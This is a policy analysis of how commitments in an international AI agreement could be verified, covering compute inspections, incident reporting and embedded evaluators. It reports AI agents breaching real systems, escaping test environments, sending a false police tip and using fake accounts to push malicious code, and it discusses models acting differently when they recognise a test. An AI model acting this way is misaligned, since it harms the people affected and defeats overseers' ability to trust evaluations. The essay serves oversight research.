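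The automatic trigger addresses a weakness, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to great powers protecting violators. That can't be the whole explanation, because states have not requested inspections of countries without such protection either. But a trigger would help whatever the reason for their reluctance.

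False alarms would be the main difficulty. Suppose the network covers 1,000 large data centres and tests each one daily, and that an honest site sets off an alarm only once in 1,000 days. The result would be

1,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 365

false alarms a year, compared with the 200 industry inspections that the OPCW carried out in 2025. The false-alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment with one chip was far higher than this. A government could also set off alarms deliberately with harmless work that looks like training, until everyone stopped taking them seriously. If the rules for the trigger were public, a cheater could stay just below them, and if they were secret, the accused would suspect that someone had rigged them.

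A trigger would work better in stages. An alarm could first require the operator to open the sealed records for the hours in question, which would take little effort and would not imply wrongdoing. Inspectors would go only if the records were missing or did not match. Even then, a government with something to hide could refuse them entry, as New South Wales did when it kept UN inspectors out of its prisons although Australia had already agreed to the visit. The agreement could at least treat a refusal as a violation in itself, which the monitor would report without a vote.

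The trigger would also do little to detect secret sites, because only sites connected to the network can cause an alarm. Grid data might reveal a large secret site, but the data would usually come from the government or utilities it controls.

### Who carries the burden

Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" worry more about who would face inspections than about whether inspections would work. They argue that arms-control agreements have tended to add inspections and reporting duties without giving the inspected states an equal power to contest the findings. The usual example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires only its other members to accept inspections. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

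An agreement based on commitment A would start out differently, because most large data centres are in the United States and China, and those two countries would carry most of the burden. That could change as the threshold fell and smaller countries' data centres came under the rules. Countries outside the agreement might also lose the ability to buy chips. If the two large powers alone wrote the inspection manual, other countries would have good reason to stay out, and any that did could host an undeclared site.

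A right to reply to findings would help, but a government without its own specialists could make little use of it. The agreement could include funding for independent experts to advise any state that disputes a finding. It could also allow that state to have a second laboratory repeat the test, much as the host of a chemical inspection can keep part of a sample. The same rules should apply to every site above a given size, whoever owns it.

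### Too dual-use, too secret, too fast

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train a medical model or help create a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds sarin has therefore found a violation, but 10,000 chips could belong to an ordinary business. This is a serious problem for commitments B and D but matters much less for commitment A, which concerns the size of a training run, not its purpose. Chemical inspectors, too, spend most of their time on legal goods.

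Secrecy is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart note that a government might come to guard the code and contents of its best models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Sealed records would keep these from the monitor on most days, but every rerun would send some of them to the shared data centre. Rivals have given up on inspections over smaller obstacles. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections a year, with the Americans wanting seven and the Soviets offering three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. The United States and China might similarly agree to chip counts and network limits, which expose little, and leave reruns for later.

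The rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have lasted since 1997 because chemical weapons have changed slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an inspection manual could be out of date before inspectors finish their training. Counting chips will work much the same way for the next generation of hardware, but software that detects AI training from its power use may need constant revision. Negotiators could put the right to count, seal and rerun in the agreement and leave the technical details to a manual that the monitor's staff can change. The compute threshold needs its own revision procedure, for the reasons given earlier.

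A count of training operations also misses the improvements that developers make to a model after training. Scher and Thiergart concede that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a good enough guide to danger. Compute accounting could cover this later work, since it records every chip-hour regardless of what the chip was doing, but the monitor would then have to check a great many customers' jobs. Network limits would not cover it, because they are designed to let models keep running.

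### Paying the inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few people would take such a pay cut, and the best inspectors would soon get offers from the companies they inspect. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it also limits its staff to seven years of service.

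Most of the work doesn't require such engineers. Technicians can check serial numbers, seals and cables. The monitor would need highly paid specialists to design the reruns, look for disguised work and investigate alarms, but perhaps 100 would be enough. At $1 million each, they would cost $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's whole annual budget of €83 million. But chips cost $50,000 each in the smuggling case mentioned earlier (2,400 for $120 million). At that price, the chips at a single site with 100,000 of them would cost about $5 billion, and the specialists' annual pay would be 2 percent of that.

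The obstacle is therefore more political than financial. Governments that pay their OPCW contributions late may be reluctant to approve salaries several times those of their own ministers. Companies could lend the monitor their engineers, but they would inspect their employers' competitors and later return to those employers. A fee on large data centres could instead fund permanent staff, who would be barred from working for an inspected company for a year or two after leaving. The monitor would have to pay them during that time, or few would accept the job.

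## Checking what developers do with their models

Commitments B, C and D concern conduct, such as whether a data centre's owner tested its latest model, reported an accident or supplied an army. Inspectors can't learn this by counting chips, even if they count every one in the data centre. Most of the evidence is in test results, logs and internal messages, which the developer or the user of the model controls.

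### What governments and developers already report

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights requires each state to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it deals with AI used by public authorities and private companies. The reports go to a conference of the member governments, whereas reports under the UN human rights treaties go to independent experts. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it did not get them in its first year, so no first report can be due before 2028. The convention also does not cover national defence, so it would not help with a military version of commitment D.

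Companies can already report under the G7's Hiroshima process, a 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They answer a questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Participation is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. The promises can also be too vague to check. In a document that links its practices to the Hiroshima code, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says it does "thorough testing to identify potential risks" before releasing new models, a description that almost any amount of testing would satisfy.

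The law now requires more of developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A code of practice that many of them have signed sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

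### Checking a developer's own account

Commitment B most resembles the review of state reports by a human rights committee. The developer writes an account of its own conduct, and an evaluator, which has more expertise than the public, looks for gaps in it. Evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review its developer's safety claims. The best-documented example is the work of METR, an American non-profit, on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models.

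METR's reviews have found faults in developers' arguments. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

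A METR review in October reached a similarly mixed conclusion about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples, left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an expert would conclude from the public report alone.

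An evaluator may agree with a developer about the level of risk but disagree about whether the developer should have acted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Commitment B includes a promise to act on test results, so such disagreements would be common, and rival governments would find them much harder to settle.

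Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that claims like these are not ready for verification. She says that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Her argument is convincing for loss of control, but it applies less to narrow tests that a second laboratory could repeat, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer network.

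### Access, redactions and the right to publish

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had since begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

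As METR has gained more access to developers' information, it has also had more to leave out of its reports. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions.

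OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators for a more limited programme, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of this, because nobody outside OpenAI can read its internal messages and evaluators may not talk freely to employees the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

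Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team, a longer stay and a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way.

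| | METR's October review | METR team at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Internal tools and workspace | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact anything | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public material |
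| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| How it ends | With the review | Anthropic can withdraw access | After four months | After six weeks |

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use. An international monitor would still need to know about the problem during the delay, or the developer could release the model before anyone objected.

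The companies can end all of these arrangements or let them lapse. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and that METR has too few staff. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority but probably underrates its usefulness, since METR has published several findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. METR also accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to models.

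METR's team has far better access than any human rights committee, but its position is much less secure. A government under review can neither edit a committee's observations nor dismiss the committee. METR's team also covers only companies that want it there. METR lists three assessments that it carried out without company involvement, all of Chinese models that anyone could download. It could test those models but could not examine how the developers had trained or monitored them.

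### Incidents that came to light late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

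The government heard about the breach at least 63 days after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. With a deadline of 15 days from the breach, Australian officials would have heard at least 48 days sooner and could have checked their logs soon after the breach. But deadlines usually run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so the effect would have depended on when OpenAI found out.

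The definition of an incident may matter more than the number of days. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breach that exposed health records would probably not qualify on that ground, and any report would have gone to California's government, not Australia's. Commitment C would have to cover serious intrusions as well as injuries and require the developer to notify the country where the victim is.

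A deadline would have helped less in the second case. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had the message but presumably could not tell that a model had written it. To detect the incident sooner, either Anthropic would have had to search its logs earlier or the message would have needed a label identifying its source.

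Searching the logs is difficult even for a developer that wants to find everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of the company's cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore helped before METR had read anything, much as a ministry can discover problems while preparing a state report.

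Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Random checks by an evaluator would have been hopeless at this scale. If each incident took up one transcript, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 would include any of them is

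1 − (1 − 4/481,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00008

or less than 0.01 percent. An evaluator looking for rare incidents needs search software of its own, because otherwise it depends on one model's judgement of another model from the same developer. Finding all four known cases is also weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 percent of the time, and more often if its designers had used those four cases to build it.

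Independent testers can be quicker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of them the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, date the incident to July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), so the public heard within about five weeks. By their account, OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, but OpenAI did not disclose it until the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that events had been much worse than the company first implied.

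Commitment C resembles the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed within months of Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet Union had announced that accident only after a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away detected the fallout. An AI agent leaves no similar physical trace in other countries. Its victims may see a strange login or a spam message, but usually only the developer can connect that to a model.

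### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

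These powers address much of Gyges's complaint about METR, because a developer cannot revoke them. They also do not depend on one government accusing another, as a challenge inspection does. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a suspected risk, and the Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission has moved cautiously so far. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as early as that month, after they disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

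Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover these incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not a test that reached the internet by mistake. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest at the stage when a developer knows least about its model. An international agreement could close this gap by covering any test in which a model can reach outside systems, whether or not anyone intended it to.

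### Why a good test result can mislead

Evaluators may be unable to make tests hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR often measures a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete half the time. Once models can do several days' work, testers have to write much longer tasks and pay experts to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. If a model passes nearly every available test, testers learn only that its ability is above a certain level.

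Reviews also arrive late. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report covered models as they stood on 15 July and came out 97 and 113 days after that date. This is very fast by the treaty bodies' standards. But METR had already published an assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, so a finding that the July models were dangerous would have come too late to prevent their use.

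Tests find common behaviour more easily than rare behaviour. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21 percent of the British institute's 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of showing at least one case. If the model had taken such actions once in 10,000 runs, all 43 runs would have had a 0.4 percent chance of showing one. Customers run popular models far more often than any tester can, so they would probably see such rare behaviour first.

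Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chemical inspectors do not face this problem, because a nerve agent does not change when a laboratory analyses it. In the British tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they were better trained or could tell that they were being evaluated. A clean result under commitment B would be hard to interpret without a way to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

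A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also do things it would otherwise avoid. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that letter, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A developer that reports its own incident will tend to favour the more harmless explanation, which is a good reason to let an outsider read the transcripts.

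Models that a company uses only internally are harder still to judge, because evaluators have no record of public use to draw on. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model overall was an unreleased one that its report calls Model 2. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce could not publish a dangerous finding about an internal model at OpenAI.

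The rules on developers' internal use of their models are weak. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. California's summaries of internal risks go to state officials, not to the public or other governments. If commitment B applied only to releases, a developer could use its most dangerous model internally for a year without breaking it, so the duty to test would have to begin before internal use.

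### Uses closed to outsiders

For ordinary customers, checking commitment D is a little like checking the end use of an exported machine. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see more from its logs than an export official can from one factory visit, and it can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. The comparison fails when a user downloads a model and runs it privately, because the developer then receives no logs. Even on its own servers, the developer may not be able to tell from a request to analyse satellite images whether the customer is planning a harvest or an air strike.

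Military use is almost completely closed to outside checks. The AI Act does not apply to it, and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI study the companies' models, not what an army does with them. On a classified government network, even the developer may not know how its model is used. Verifiers would have to rely on the government's own report and, after a suspected violation, an investigation like those the OPCW carried out in Syria.

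Those investigators had bomb fragments and chemical samples, but the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions concerns what happened on a screen before the weapon was fired. The best evidence would be the armed forces' own log of who saw the AI's recommendation, for how long, and whether they could have rejected it. A government could give a monitor hashes of these logs as officers create them, as in the proposed checks on training runs, and show the monitor the relevant record after a disputed strike. The monitor could then check whether the record had changed since it was hashed, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision or just pressed the button.
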